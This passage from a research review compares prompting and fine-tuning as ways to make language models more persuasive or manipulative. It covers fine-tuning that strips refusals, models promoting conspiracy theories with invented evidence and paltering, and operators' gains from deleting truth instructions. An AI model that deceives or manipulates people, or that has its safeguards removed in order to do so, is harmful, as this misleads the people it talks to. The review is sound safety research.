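| Llama, fine-tuning | 0.75 | 0.70 | −1 | +2 |

Fine-tuning shifted traits most on average, but only because of its effect on agreeableness. On Llama, it raised that trait by 0.95, compared with 0.32 for the examples in the prompt. Across the other four traits, the examples did slightly better on both models. Openness barely changed under any method, probably because the models already displayed it.

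Handa and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning has the strongest effect but reduces capability, while examples preserve it. Their results only partly support this. Fine-tuning and examples lowered Gemma's MMLU score by the same amount, and fine-tuned Llama did slightly better than prompted Llama on both tests. The clear difference is in Gemma's GAIA score. Each benchmark result comes from a single run on part of the test, so gaps of a few points could be noise. Steering reduced capability the most, with a loss of up to 45 points on MMLU when used to raise agreeableness.

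Fine-tuning also had larger side effects on social bias. It changed Gemma's score on a stereotyping test by an average of 13 points, up or down, compared with 3 for examples in the prompt. For Llama, the averages were 9 and 6.

The comparison wasn't quite even. The prompt showed examples of all five traits and then told the model to adopt one of them strongly, whereas each fine-tuned model was trained on many examples of a single trait. The classifier also came from the same earlier project as the training data, which may have favoured models that had learned the style of that data.

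The change most relevant to manipulation would probably be a decrease in agreeableness, but the prompting and fine-tuning experiments included only attempts to increase it. Even a successful decrease would only show that a model sounds more disagreeable, and a skilled manipulator may sound extremely agreeable.

*Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) also found that explicit personality cues in the prompt consistently overrode steering. The paper describes fine-tuning as more reliable for broad changes, but bases this on other researchers' results.

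### The same examples by both routes

A fair test would use the same examples in the prompt and in the training data. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, did this for instruction following. They used base versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, which had not yet been trained as assistants, and tested each method with between 3 and 250 examples. They also fine-tuned on up to 4,000 examples, far more than would fit in the prompt.

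On Mistral, prompting and fine-tuning produced nearly identical first replies with up to 50 examples, but fine-tuning did better with more. On Llama, prompting did better with 3 to 30 examples, and fine-tuning needed 2,000 or more to match prompting's best score. Prompting stopped improving after about 30 examples on both models, much earlier than in the 2024 jailbreaking research, so the benefit of adding examples evidently depends on the task.

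The second reply, however, improved with fine-tuning and got worse as examples were added to the prompt, eventually becoming worse than with no examples. Each example had one question and one answer, and the prompted models seem to have copied that format too closely. When the researchers used a few two-exchange examples instead, Llama's second-reply score rose from 5.31 to 6.44 out of 10. Better examples can therefore reverse some of the decline, but fine-tuning improved the second reply without them.

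Manipulative pressure often builds over a conversation, so a prompt full of single manipulative replies might produce a convincing opening but fail to sustain the manipulation. Examples of whole conversations might work better, but they use far more tokens. At 1,500 tokens each, 128 conversations would take up 192,000 tokens.

Neither method is consistently better in other matched comparisons. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, gave models new information either in context or through fine-tuning and tested what they could do with it. Models generalised more flexibly overall when the information was in context. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) compared the two methods using artificial languages with fixed grammars. Fine-tuning was better on new material from the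 language the model had learned, but the two methods did equally well on material that differed from that language.

None of these tasks required a model to overcome its safety training. Zhao and colleagues used base models, which had not been trained to refuse, and the other two studies dealt with knowledge and grammar. In a model trained to refuse, fine-tuning could have an advantage that these experiments would not show.

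### From examples to influence on people

Most of this evidence comes from using software to judge what a model writes. It suggests that examples can bring out behaviour that safety training had made rare, and that a modest number of examples can sometimes rival fine-tuning. It is therefore reasonable to expect that examples of manipulation would make a model more likely to manipulate, though how much more is unknown.

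Prompting a model to use manipulative tactics may not make it more persuasive. When Akbulut and colleagues instructed Gemini 3 Pro to use them, the instruction usually made no detectable difference to how many people it persuaded. Examples could work better than that instruction if they showed the model both which tactic to use and when to use it. But they could equally make the model copy a script that doesn't suit the person it is talking to.

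To settle this, an experiment would need to use the same manipulative conversations as prompt examples for one copy of a model and as training data for another, then randomly assign people to talk to one of these or to an unmodified copy. A fourth group would need to talk to a copy given only a written instruction, because eight examples had less effect than an instruction in the comparison by Li and colleagues.

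## Does removing refusals by fine-tuning add anything to a prompt?

Fine-tuning can make a model comply with requests it would otherwise refuse. Whether this makes the model more persuasive depends on how often it would have refused when given only a prompt. The most direct test so far is *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), in which people discussed conspiracy theories with GPT-4o. A version fine-tuned to stop refusing was at most slightly more persuasive than the standard one, which hardly ever refused either.

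### Losing refusals through fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can weaken refusals even when nobody intends it to. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, trained two models on a popular collection of ordinary instructions and answers, then gave them 330 harmful requests. GPT-4 scored the replies from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and the share scoring 5 rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2-7b-Chat. The categories in which refusals weakened most consistently included fraud and deception, and political campaigning. These are close to manipulation, but the test didn't measure whether the answers would have influenced anyone.

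Both models are now long out of date. Later studies have found the same effect in newer ones, though they disagree about its size. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues at the National Research Council Canada trained small Llama and Mistral models on harmless data, and the models fulfilled substantially more unsafe requests in every case. They repeated each training run five times, changing only the random seed. The widest gap was between two copies of a Llama model, which fulfilled 73% and 82% of the unsafe requests. When they trained Llama on its own answers to the same questions, its refusals weakened far less, so the cause was probably the unfamiliar answers rather than training itself.

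According to *RefusalGuard* (2026), even training on school mathematics problems substantially weakened refusals in a Gemma and a Llama model, though less than training on harmful data did. However, *Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that ordinary harmless data had only a modest effect in newer small models, and concluded that the most important factor is whether the training teaches a model to answer requests it used to refuse.

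There is less doubt about what happens when someone deliberately trains a model to stop refusing. In *Jailbreak-Tuning*, Murphy and colleagues (2025) removed refusals from several companies' closed models, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss, OpenAI trained a copy of it to stop refusing. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report that this copy refused almost 0% of the time and kept its scores on general benchmarks.

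This kind of training seems to change a model's willingness more than its knowledge. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) found that harmless training raised speech-input models' compliance with harmful requests from single digits to as much as 87%, yet their internal signals still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) similarly attributes refusal in text models to a fragile but recoverable mechanism that routes harmful requests to a refusal.

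A refusal can also make a model look less skilled than it is. On one biology test, gpt-oss with its safety training intact scored zero because it refused to answer. After further training, it beat the human experts' score. But that training covered biology as well as compliance, and Wallace and colleagues attribute their gains on biology tests partly to removing refusals and partly to new ability. Measuring the effect of removing refusals alone requires a model trained to comply but not to be better at the task.

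### Conspiracy theories with and without refusals

In the first of their four experiments, Costello and colleagues used a version of GPT-4o that FAR.AI had fine-tuned to refuse as little as possible while keeping its abilities. FAR.AI had not trained the model to persuade. The four experiments had 3,996 American participants in total.

Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. Only people who answered between 25 and 75 could continue. The researchers randomly assigned them to a model instructed to either promote or debunk the theory. Participants typically sent four or five messages and then rated their belief again immediately afterwards.

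The change in belief measures persuasion, not manipulation. But the prompt allowed the model to invent evidence, and an automated fact-checker scored its claims, so there is separate evidence of deception. The experiment had no control group without a persuasive conversation, because earlier experiments had found almost no change in belief among people who talked to an AI about something unrelated.

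The second experiment used standard GPT-4o with the same prompt. The third kept that model but removed the prompt's permission to invent evidence and added an instruction to use only accurate arguments. In the table, belief changes are in points on the 0–100 scale. "False claims" are the share of checkable claims supporting the model's assigned side that the fact-checker scored below 40 out of 100.

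| | Fine-tuned GPT-4o | Standard GPT-4o | Standard GPT-4o, told to be truthful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,092 | 814 | 818 |
| Compliance when promoting | 97% | 97% | 85.2% |
| Belief change, promoting | +13.6 | +11.9 | +4.55 |
| Belief change, debunking | −12.1 | −12.9 | −11.0 |
| False claims, promoting | 26.5% | 22.8% | 5.9% |
| False claims, debunking | 11.8% | 4.5% | 4.0% |

The fine-tuned model raised belief by 1.7 points more than the standard one, a difference that could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval −0.4 to 3.9, p = 0.106). Fine-tuning might therefore have added as much as a third to the standard model's effect, or nothing. The researchers also recruited the two samples separately instead of randomly assigning people to the two models, so a difference between the samples could have created or hidden a small effect, although the two groups were similar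 in average age and political outlook.

The small gap isn't surprising. The standard model tried to promote the theory in 97% of conversations, according to the judge from the APE test, so there were almost no refusals for fine-tuning to remove. OpenAI evidently hadn't trained GPT-4o to refuse to argue for a conspiracy theory under this prompt.

Fine-tuning did affect the model's accuracy. Both models were allowed to invent evidence, but when arguing against conspiracy theories, the fine-tuned one made false claims more than twice as often as the standard one, even though the facts were usually on its side. Counting only refusals would not have revealed this difference. However, FAR.AI's model is a single fine-tuned copy, and Fraser and colleagues found that copies trained on the same data can differ noticeably.

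In other respects, people responded to the two models in much the same way. In both experiments, they thought the model promoting the theory gave them more new information and better arguments than the one debunking it, and they found it less adversarial. Everyone who had talked to a promoting model then had a second conversation, in which an AI rebutted the false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points among those who had talked to the fine-tuned model and by 15.4 among those who had talked to the standard one, and both groups ended up believing the theory less than they had at the start. The correction came immediately, so the experiments don't show how easy it would be to undo the effects after a week or a month.

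### What the instruction to be truthful changed

Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments reduced its effect by much more than fine-tuning had increased it. Belief in the theory rose by only 4.55 points, while debunking worked about as well as before. This sample was about 11 years younger on average than the second sample, but age did not reliably predict how much people's beliefs changed across the four experiments, so the age difference probably doesn't explain the result.

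One reason for the smaller effect is that the model complied less often. In 14.8% of conversations it didn't make the case for the theory, and in many of these it began laying out accurate facts and ended up arguing the other side. These conversations lowered belief by an average of 14.4 points. The model may also have been less persuasive when it did comply. A simple formula separates the two:

E = c·e1 + (1 − c)·e0

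Here E is the average effect across all conversations, c is compliance, e1 is the average effect when the model complies and e0 is the average effect when it doesn't. For the truth-instructed model:

4.55 = 0.852·e1 + 0.148·(−14.4)

This gives an e1 of about 7.8 points. Costello and colleagues separately calculated that the compliant conversations kept 64% of the standard model's effect, which would be a similar 7.6 points or so.

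The truth instruction lowered the overall effect by about 7.3 points, from 11.9 to 4.55. If the model had always complied and raised belief by 7.8 points each time, the effect would have fallen by only about 4 points. The other 3 or so come from conversations where it didn't comply. On these numbers, weaker arguments contributed slightly more to the fall than non-compliance did, although the paper attributes it largely to non-compliance.

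Even so, 7.8 points is a considerable effect for a model that was mostly telling the truth. The model could still select suggestive facts and leave out the context that would make them look innocent, which the paper calls paltering, or using true statements to mislead. Paltering misrepresents the evidence, so it fits El-Sayed and colleagues' definition of manipulation. Accurate conversations also raised belief in the experiments without the truth instruction. There, the most accurate quarter of the promoting conversations raised it by 10.7 points with the fine-tuned model and 11.5 with the standard one, not far from the overall averages. A fact-checker who checked each claim separately would find little wrong with many of these conversations.

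### When refusals are worth removing

The same formula gives a rough estimate of what fine-tuning could add. Suppose it raises compliance to 100% and doesn't change how persuasive the model is when it complies. The average effect then rises from E to e1, and the gain is:

e1 − E = (1 − c)(e1 − e0)

The first factor is how often the prompted model fails to comply. If it always complies, the gain is zero, however persuasive the model is. The second factor is the difference between conversations in which the model complies and those in which it doesn't.

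Standard GPT-4o complied in 97% of conversations (c = 0.97). If the few non-compliant conversations also lowered belief by 14.4 points, removing them would add only about 0.8 points, or about 3.3 for the truth-instructed version. But an operator who controls the system prompt could gain more than twice the latter amount without any training, by deleting the truth instruction. The instruction only limits such an operator if the developer builds it into the model or adds it where the operator can't remove it.

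The gain also depends on how a model declines. A short refusal gives people little reason to change their minds, so e0 is probably close to zero. If the model argues for the other side instead, e0 is negative, and the operator gains more by stopping it.

The calculation assumes that forcing a model to comply doesn't make it less capable, which isn't always true. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) presents widespread evidence that attacks on a model's safeguards can make its answers less useful. However, *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) found that the most capable Claude models had only a small loss of capability on biology tests. The fine-tuned GPT-4o was no less persuasive than the standard one, so there is no sign of a large loss there either.

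It also assumes that the model would be as persuasive in the conversations where it had previously declined as in the others. If GPT-4o declined mostly when a theory had few facts in its favour, those theories would be the hardest to argue for truthfully, and 3.3 points would be an overestimate.

### Four newer models

In the fourth experiment, Costello and colleagues randomly assigned 1,272 people to one of four newer models, and again told the models to promote or debunk the theory. The models had their default safeguards and were allowed to invent evidence. The table covers the people whose model was told to promote the theory.

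| Model | Compliance | Belief change | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | +23.2 | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | 94% | +20.9 | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | +16.1 | 88.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 21.4% | −14.0 | 3.6% |

Fine-tuning the first three models to stop refusing would probably gain an operator very little. With e0 again set at −14.4, full compliance would add about 1 point for Claude, 2 for Grok and 4 for Gemini. These figures are rough because nobody has published e0 for these models and Google upgraded Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro partway through the experiment.

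All three newer models raised belief by more than GPT-4o had, with or without fine-tuning. Someone trying to spread a conspiracy theory might have gained more by switching to a newer model than by removing an older one's refusals. But the comparison is across separate samples, and the newer models wrote about twice as much per conversation as standard GPT-4o, so it's hard to tell how much of the increase came from better arguments. It doesn't seem to have come from more lying, since Claude had the smallest share of false claims of the three and the largest average effect.

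People were much less ready to spread the theories than to believe them. Participants wrote an imaginary social media post before and after the conversation and rated how likely they would be to share it. The proportion who would publish a post supporting the theory rose by almost 9 percentage points after Claude or Grok promoted it, and by about 4 after Gemini did, but none of these increases was statistically significant. Debunking cut the proportion by 24 points. An increase of 20 points in private belief may therefore overstate the effect on what people do, at least on what they post in public.

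GPT-5.2, by contrast, argued against the theory in 62.5% of the conversations where it was told to promote it, and refused outright in another 15.6%. Its refusal rate alone would make it look fairly compliant. GPT-5.1 refused at a similar rate on conspiracy theories in the APE test, but we can't conclude that it would have promoted them in the remaining conversations without knowing how often it argued against them.

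Removing GPT-5.2's refusals could make a large difference. If the model became as persuasive as Grok, its average effect would rise from −14.0 to +20.9, a gain of almost 35 points. Even if it complied every time and convinced nobody, the average effect would rise by 14 points, to zero, because the model would no longer debunk the theory.

The same reasoning applies to the plainly harmful claims in APE. The recent GPT and Claude models that Kowal and colleagues tested rarely complied when prompted, so fine-tuning could elicit much more from them. Gemini 3 Pro usually complied, so fine-tuning would add much less. Most models will argue whichever side an operator chooses on ordinary political or financial questions, so removing refusals should add little there for any of these models.

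### Is GPT-5.2 unwilling or unable?

One objection is that GPT-5.2 may lack both the skill and the willingness to promote a conspiracy theory. If so, removing its refusals would produce a model that tried to persuade people and mostly failed, and the 35-point gain would not be real.

The formula can't settle this, because GPT-5.2 complied so rarely that the estimate depends heavily on how much its non-compliant conversations lowered belief, which is unknown. If they lowered it by 14.4 points, as GPT-4o's did, the compliant ones must have lowered it by about 12.5 points, which would make GPT-5.2 a very poor promoter. If they lowered it by 20 points, the compliant ones raised it by about 8. If they lowered it by 23.3 points, the compliant ones raised it by 20, which would put GPT-5.2 level with Grok.

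GPT-5.2 can clearly persuade people. It lowered belief by 14 points on average even among those whose belief it was told to raise. But making a convincing case for something false may require different skills, or at least a readiness to invent evidence. Only 3.6% of GPT-5.2's claims were false when it was told to promote a theory, compared with 5.9% for GPT-4o when it was told to be truthful. The truth-instructed GPT-4o was about a third less persuasive than the standard version, even when it complied. A GPT-5.2 that no longer refused but still avoided falsehoods might be similarly limited. It might also argue half-heartedly, which the measure of compliance would not detect.

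An experiment with a helpful-only version of GPT-5.2 could distinguish between these possibilities. Researchers would randomly assign people to the ordinary or the helpful-only version and give both versions the same prompt to promote or debunk a theory. If the helpful-only version complied almost every time and raised belief by about 20 points, the ordinary model had only been unwilling. If it complied but raised belief by only a few points, while still debunking effectively, it would be either poor at arguing for false claims or still holding back.

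The researchers could tell those two apart by giving the helpful-only model a few high-quality demonstrations of the task and testing it again. A large improvement after very little training would suggest that the skill was already there, as in the experiments with password-locked models. If the model needed a lot of training to improve, it was probably learning something new. The fact-checker's scores would also show whether any improvement depended on the model becoming more willing to lie.

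OpenAI is currently the only organisation in a good position to run this experiment. *The Jailbreak Tax* recommends that developers give researchers access to versions of their models without safety training, which would let outsiders run it too. Outsiders are losing the option of fine-tuning a closed model themselves, because OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service. They could run the same experiment on an open-weight model such as gpt-oss, but they would learn only whether that model had been unwilling or unable to manipulate people.

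## Does training for persuasion move people more than a better prompt?

Removing refusals makes a model more willing to persuade, but not necessarily better at it. Training can also target skill, for example by showing the model conversations that changed people's minds. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments on this. Fine-tuning a model on persuasive conversations made it barely more persuasive, while a prompt that asked for facts and evidence made models about a quarter more persuasive than a basic prompt did.

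### Prompts, training and size on one scale

The team, which included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, ran three experiments between December 2024 and May 2025. The paper reports 76,977 participants, but many people took part more than once, so there were 42,357 different people, all adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political opinion from 0 to 100, exchanged two to ten messages with one of 19 models, and rated it again. The opinions covered 707 issues. A control group had no persuasive conversation, and the effect is the difference in final agreement between the two groups. The researchers measured persuasion but didn't count manipulative tactics.

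Each model received one of eight prompts at random. The basic prompt only told it to be as persuasive as possible. Others added a strategy, such as telling stories, appealing to the person's moral values, or drawing out their views before arguing. The most effective prompt, which told the model to supply plenty of facts and evidence, moved people by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for the basic prompt. The prompts about moral values and drawing people out did worse than the basic one.

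The researchers tested supervised fine-tuning on two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-405B, which they had already trained for general conversation. They trained copies of these models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. They also tried using a separate reward model to pick the most promising of several candidate replies.

The table compares these changes. The baseline is the average effect without the change. Baselines and gains are in points on the 0–100 scale. Each percentage is the gain divided by the baseline, except for the prompt, where the paper compares the two averages directly.

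| Change | Baseline | Gain | Relative gain | New weights for the persuader? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information prompt instead of basic prompt | 8.34 | +2.29 | 27% | No |
| Supervised fine-tuning, Llama models | 7.3 | +0.26 | 4% | Yes |
| Reward-model selection, Llama models | 7.3 | +2.32 | 32% | No |
| Reward-model selection, frontier models | 9.8 | +0.63 | 6% | No |
| Ten times more computing power in initial training | 10.6 | +1.59 | 15% | Yes (a different model) |

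The gain from supervised fine-tuning could easily be due to chance (p = 0.230). The p-value implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.7 points, so the study had enough participants to estimate the gain fairly precisely. Even the top of that range is less than a third of the information prompt's average gain.

The figure for computing power is a prediction from a line fitted across models of very different sizes. Among models that companies had trained in their own ways, the trend was too uncertain to show that size helped. Giving models personal information about the user added only 0.43 points.

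### Choosing replies instead of training the persuader

Hackenburg and colleagues made the reward model by fine-tuning GPT-4o through OpenAI's API on 56,283 conversations, training it to predict from a conversation how much a reply would change the person's belief. At each turn, the persuading model generated at least 12 candidate replies, and the participant saw only the one the reward model scored highest.

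The persuading model's weights didn't change, so it would return to its earlier behaviour as soon as an operator switched off the reward model. The paper classes this method as post-training, meaning any adaptation after a model's initial training, and concludes that post-training and prompting matter more than size or personalisation. That conclusion is reasonable for the whole system, but it doesn't show that fine-tuning a persuader works better than prompting it, and the method that did retrain the persuader added almost nothing.

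Public accounts can easily blur the distinction between fine-tuning a model and fine-tuning the judge that selects its replies. In the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025), Hackenburg said that very small models can be fine-tuned to be as persuasive as huge proprietary ones. The small Llama model did match the persuasiveness of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, but it did so because a fine-tuned judge selected its replies.

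A rough formula shows what selection can add. If the persuasiveness of the candidate replies follows a bell curve, then:

gain per reply ≈ m · ρ · σ

Here σ is how much the candidates differ in persuasiveness, ρ is the correlation between the reward model's scores and their true persuasiveness, and m depends on the number of candidates. It is about 1.63 for 12 candidates and 1.87 for the 20 used in the third experiment, so the extra eight increase the gain by only 15%. If the candidates are nearly alike, σ is small and picking the best one adds little. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that this is why selection helped the frontier models so much less than the Llama models.

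Selection also can't make very rare replies common. If a model writes a certain reply once in a million attempts, picking from 12 candidates can produce it at most 12 times in a million. Reinforcement learning on the same scores has no such limit, though it might also teach the model to manipulate people.

Selection also takes more data and computation than the information prompt, which is only a few sentences long. Selection needs thousands of records of how real people's beliefs changed, and the operator has to generate a dozen replies for each one sent.

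However, an operator can use both training and prompting. The reward model chose among replies written under the same prompt, so its gain adds to the prompt's effect. The researchers think choosing among replies to different prompts would probably work even better.

### Where 51% and 27% come from

According to the paper's abstract, post-training increased persuasiveness by as much as 51% and prompting by as much as 27%. The two percentages measure different things, so they don't show that training is nearly twice as effective.

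The 27% is an average across all the models, since 10.60 is 27% more than 8.34. The 51% almost certainly comes from one model, the small Llama. It moved people by 5.92 points without the reward model, and a 51% increase would make that about 8.9. The team's preprint, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), reports that reward-model selection raised the small Llama's effect from about 6 points to about 9.

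In points, selection gained about 3.0 and prompting about 2.3. The figure for selection is its best result, from a weak model with plenty of room to improve, while the figure for prompting is an average. Averaged over both Llama models, selection gained almost exactly as many points as the information prompt. On frontier models, it gained about a quarter as many.

The best evidence that changing a model's weights can make it more persuasive comes from an ordinary product update. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved people 3.50 points further than the August 2024 version, which was probably the same size. That gain is larger than any in the table. OpenAI has not said what training caused the difference, and it may not have been aiming at persuasion.

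The newer version also benefited more from the information prompt. Under that prompt it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under the other prompts. OpenAI's training therefore also made the model respond more strongly to a particular instruction, and a comparison of the two versions using only the basic prompt would have missed part of the improvement.

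### More claims and less accuracy

The number of checkable claims in a conversation helps explain most of these results. Across the eight prompts, each extra claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion. Reward-model selection raised the number of claims by about one per conversation for the Llama models but by much less for frontier models, where it was also less persuasive.

Hackenburg and colleagues used a version of GPT-4o with web search to check 466,769 claims. The model rated 81% of them as accurate, and its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers on a smaller sample. But the information prompt, which was the most persuasive, often made models less accurate. With the March 2025 GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate under that prompt, compared with 78% under the others. For GPT-4.5, accuracy fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82%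 to 72% in another.

On these figures, a typical conversation with the newer GPT-4o would contain nine or ten inaccurate claims under the information prompt and about two under another prompt. Misinformation can be manipulative, so a prompt that asks only for good evidence could increase manipulation without producing any appeals to guilt or fear.

Reward-model selection reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points for the Llama models. Supervised fine-tuning on persuasive conversations increased it by 4.9 points and left the models about as persuasive as before.

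False claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. In one group, the researchers told the model, Llama-3.1-405B, to use fabricated information. Its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points, and its effect on people fell by 0.73 points, which could be chance. This is a weak test because inaccuracy rose so little. But across all the conditions, models that made more inaccurate claims were also no more persuasive than models that made the same total number of claims with fewer inaccuracies. The inaccurate claims may appear because a model that has to produce 25 facts in ten minutes runs out of reliable ones.

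In the experiments on conspiracy theories, by contrast, telling GPT-4o to be truthful made it much less persuasive. The difference is probably due to the subjects, since most policy questions have plenty of true arguments on both sides, while a false conspiracy theory has few in its favour.

Combining the most persuasive choices of model, prompt, personalisation and training also increases the share of inaccurate claims. Hackenburg and colleagues used a statistical model to predict which combinations would persuade best, then checked the results in conversations they had held back. Conversations with those combinations moved people by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average conversation, and 30% of their claims were inaccurate, compared with 16%.

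### A study in which fine-tuning helped

Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, got a different result with supervised fine-tuning. They also used a version of Llama-3.1-8B, but another developer had altered theirs to refuse less. It still refused when they asked it to make a text more persuasive, so they first trained it on conspiracy websites, which overcame the remaining refusals.

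They then trained a copy of this model on claims paired with arguments for them, from a dataset Anthropic published in 2024. A third version had a further stage of training, called preference optimisation, which used pairs of arguments for the same claim and taught the model to favour the one that had changed readers' minds more.

The researchers randomly assigned 835 Americans to five groups. Each person read short texts on ten political issues, such as whether to keep the penny in circulation or expand the Supreme Court, and rated their agreement with a claim before and after each text. Four groups read texts written by a model and personalised to their values and background. The fifth read a single sentence stating the claim. The table shows the average change on the study's own agreement scale.

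| Text | People | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| One neutral sentence | 156 | 0.056 |
| Llama, conspiracy training only | 164 | 0.103 |
| Llama, then persuasive fine-tuning | 175 | 0.178 |
| Llama, then preference optimisation as well | 176 | 0.185 |
| GPT-4 | 164 | 0.055 |

Persuasive fine-tuning increased the change by 73% compared with conspiracy training alone. The standardised difference (the gap divided by the typical spread between people) was d = 0.30 (p = 0.006). Preference optimisation had no detectable further effect (d = 0.03), and GPT-4 did no better than the neutral sentence (d = −0.01). The study measured persuasion and didn't look for manipulative tactics.

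The result for preference optimisation does not rule out a worthwhile extra gain. The group sizes and spreads imply a 95% confidence interval of about −0.05 to +0.06 for the extra change, compared with a total gain of 0.076 from persuasive fine-tuning. The researchers also drew the training pairs for preference optimisation from the dataset they had just used for fine-tuning, which probably left the model less to learn.

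More seriously, the study lacks the comparison needed to tell whether training beats prompting. No group read texts from a Llama model that was willing to write persuasively but hadn't been trained to. The closest was the model trained on conspiracy websites, which had learned to continue a web page from its title. The next stage of training taught it to write an argument for a claim. Much of the improvement might come from learning what kind of text to produce, which you can often explain to an ordinary model in a one-sentence prompt.

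GPT-4 can't stand in for the missing comparison because it's a different model, and its texts were surprisingly ineffective given that it had a persuasive prompt and the reader's profile. In the larger study, a 200-word message from GPT-4o moved people by 6.1 points without any conversation. Either the prompt that Dalmiere and colleagues gave GPT-4 was poor or something else about their set-up suppressed its effect. The fine-tuned model's average in the table is about three times GPT-4's, but this doesn't show that a small fine-tuned model is three times as persuasive as a well-prompted large one.

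The study's two statistical analyses also conflict in places, so one of them probably contains an error. The researchers added the second because the effect of training depended on what people thought beforehand, which broke an assumption of the planned analysis. The second analysis puts GPT-4 ahead of the neutral sentence by between 0.10 and 0.15 at low, middle and high levels of initial agreement, although the two groups' averages were practically identical. It also puts the preference-optimised model well behind the fine-tuned one, although its average was slightly higher. The analyses are consistent on persuasive fine-tuning, which had a large advantage over conspiracy training among people who initially disagreed (0.146) and very little among those who already agreed (0.019). The researchers did not preregister their plan, which they attribute to an oversight.

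### Why the two studies disagree

Model size can't explain the difference, since both studies fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. Refusals are a more plausible cause. The conspiracy training, which came before persuasive fine-tuning, was supposed to have removed them. But if the model still sometimes refused or went off topic, persuasive fine-tuning could have helped by making it comply more often, without improving its arguments. Dalmiere and colleagues don't report how often each model followed instructions.

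The training data differed too. For supervised fine-tuning, Hackenburg and colleagues selected conversations in which people had changed their minds a lot. But someone may change their mind because they were undecided to begin with or answered carelessly the first time, rather than because the model argued well. The selected conversations will therefore include many in which the model was just lucky, and supervised fine-tuning imitates those as closely as the rest. The reward model was trained on more than six times as many conversations, including failures, so it had a better chance of distinguishing the replies that made a difference.

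The format may also have mattered. Dalmiere and colleagues trained the model on single arguments and tested it on single texts. In the larger study, the model had to answer objections over several turns, and copying past conversations may not be a good way to learn that.

The most likely explanation, however, is that the two studies began with models of different ability. The Llama models in the larger study could already hold a conversation, and their prompts told them to persuade. The smaller study began with a model that had just been trained on text from conspiracy websites, which was much easier to improve on. If so, both results can be right, and supervised fine-tuning can turn a poor persuader into a competent one but adds little to a model that already follows a persuasive prompt.

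A direct test would give the same persuasive prompt to two copies of a cooperative Llama model, one with the persuasive fine-tuning and one without. If the two copies were almost equally persuasive, the fine-tuning had mostly taught the model the task. If the fine-tuned copy were still much more persuasive, the dataset of arguments would explain the difference, and it would be worth finding out why 9,000 successful conversations had so little effect.

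### Prompted models against expert persuaders

Newer models have become very persuasive without special training for it. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with human persuaders. They did not fine-tune any of the models, and on political issues they used the information prompt that had worked best in the 2025 experiments.

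The human opponents included winners of a persuasion tournament, debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm. The debaters chose the issues and researched them in advance, and the best persuaders could win £1,000. Participants didn't know whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved opinions compared with an unrelated chat, and how much further the AI moved them, in points on a 0–100 scale.

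| Human persuaders | Effect | AI's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place. They then made 54% more checkable claims, but their persuasiveness improved so little that the change could have been due to chance.

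The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. It wrote about 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 and took a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the models to similar lengths and speeds, the number of claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and the AI did no better than the coached debaters. The restriction reduced the models' persuasive effect by 4.2 points, more than any training method had added in the 2025 experiments. A company could therefore make its chatbot much less persuasive by shortening its replies, without retraining it.

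Participants were poor at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. The number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well than the total number of claims did. This suggests that the number of claims matters more for persuasion than their accuracy, although it doesn't show that the models were deliberately misleading anyone.

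Prompting alone also changed behaviour. The researchers gave people a £1 bonus and told Claude Opus 4.6 to persuade them to donate some of it to Save the Children by explaining what donations achieve. Claude raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, compared with 6.6 pence for canvassers whose firm had raised money for the charity for seven years.

When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on political opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. They also detected no effect on a new donation decision after about four and a half months. In the 2025 experiments, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month.

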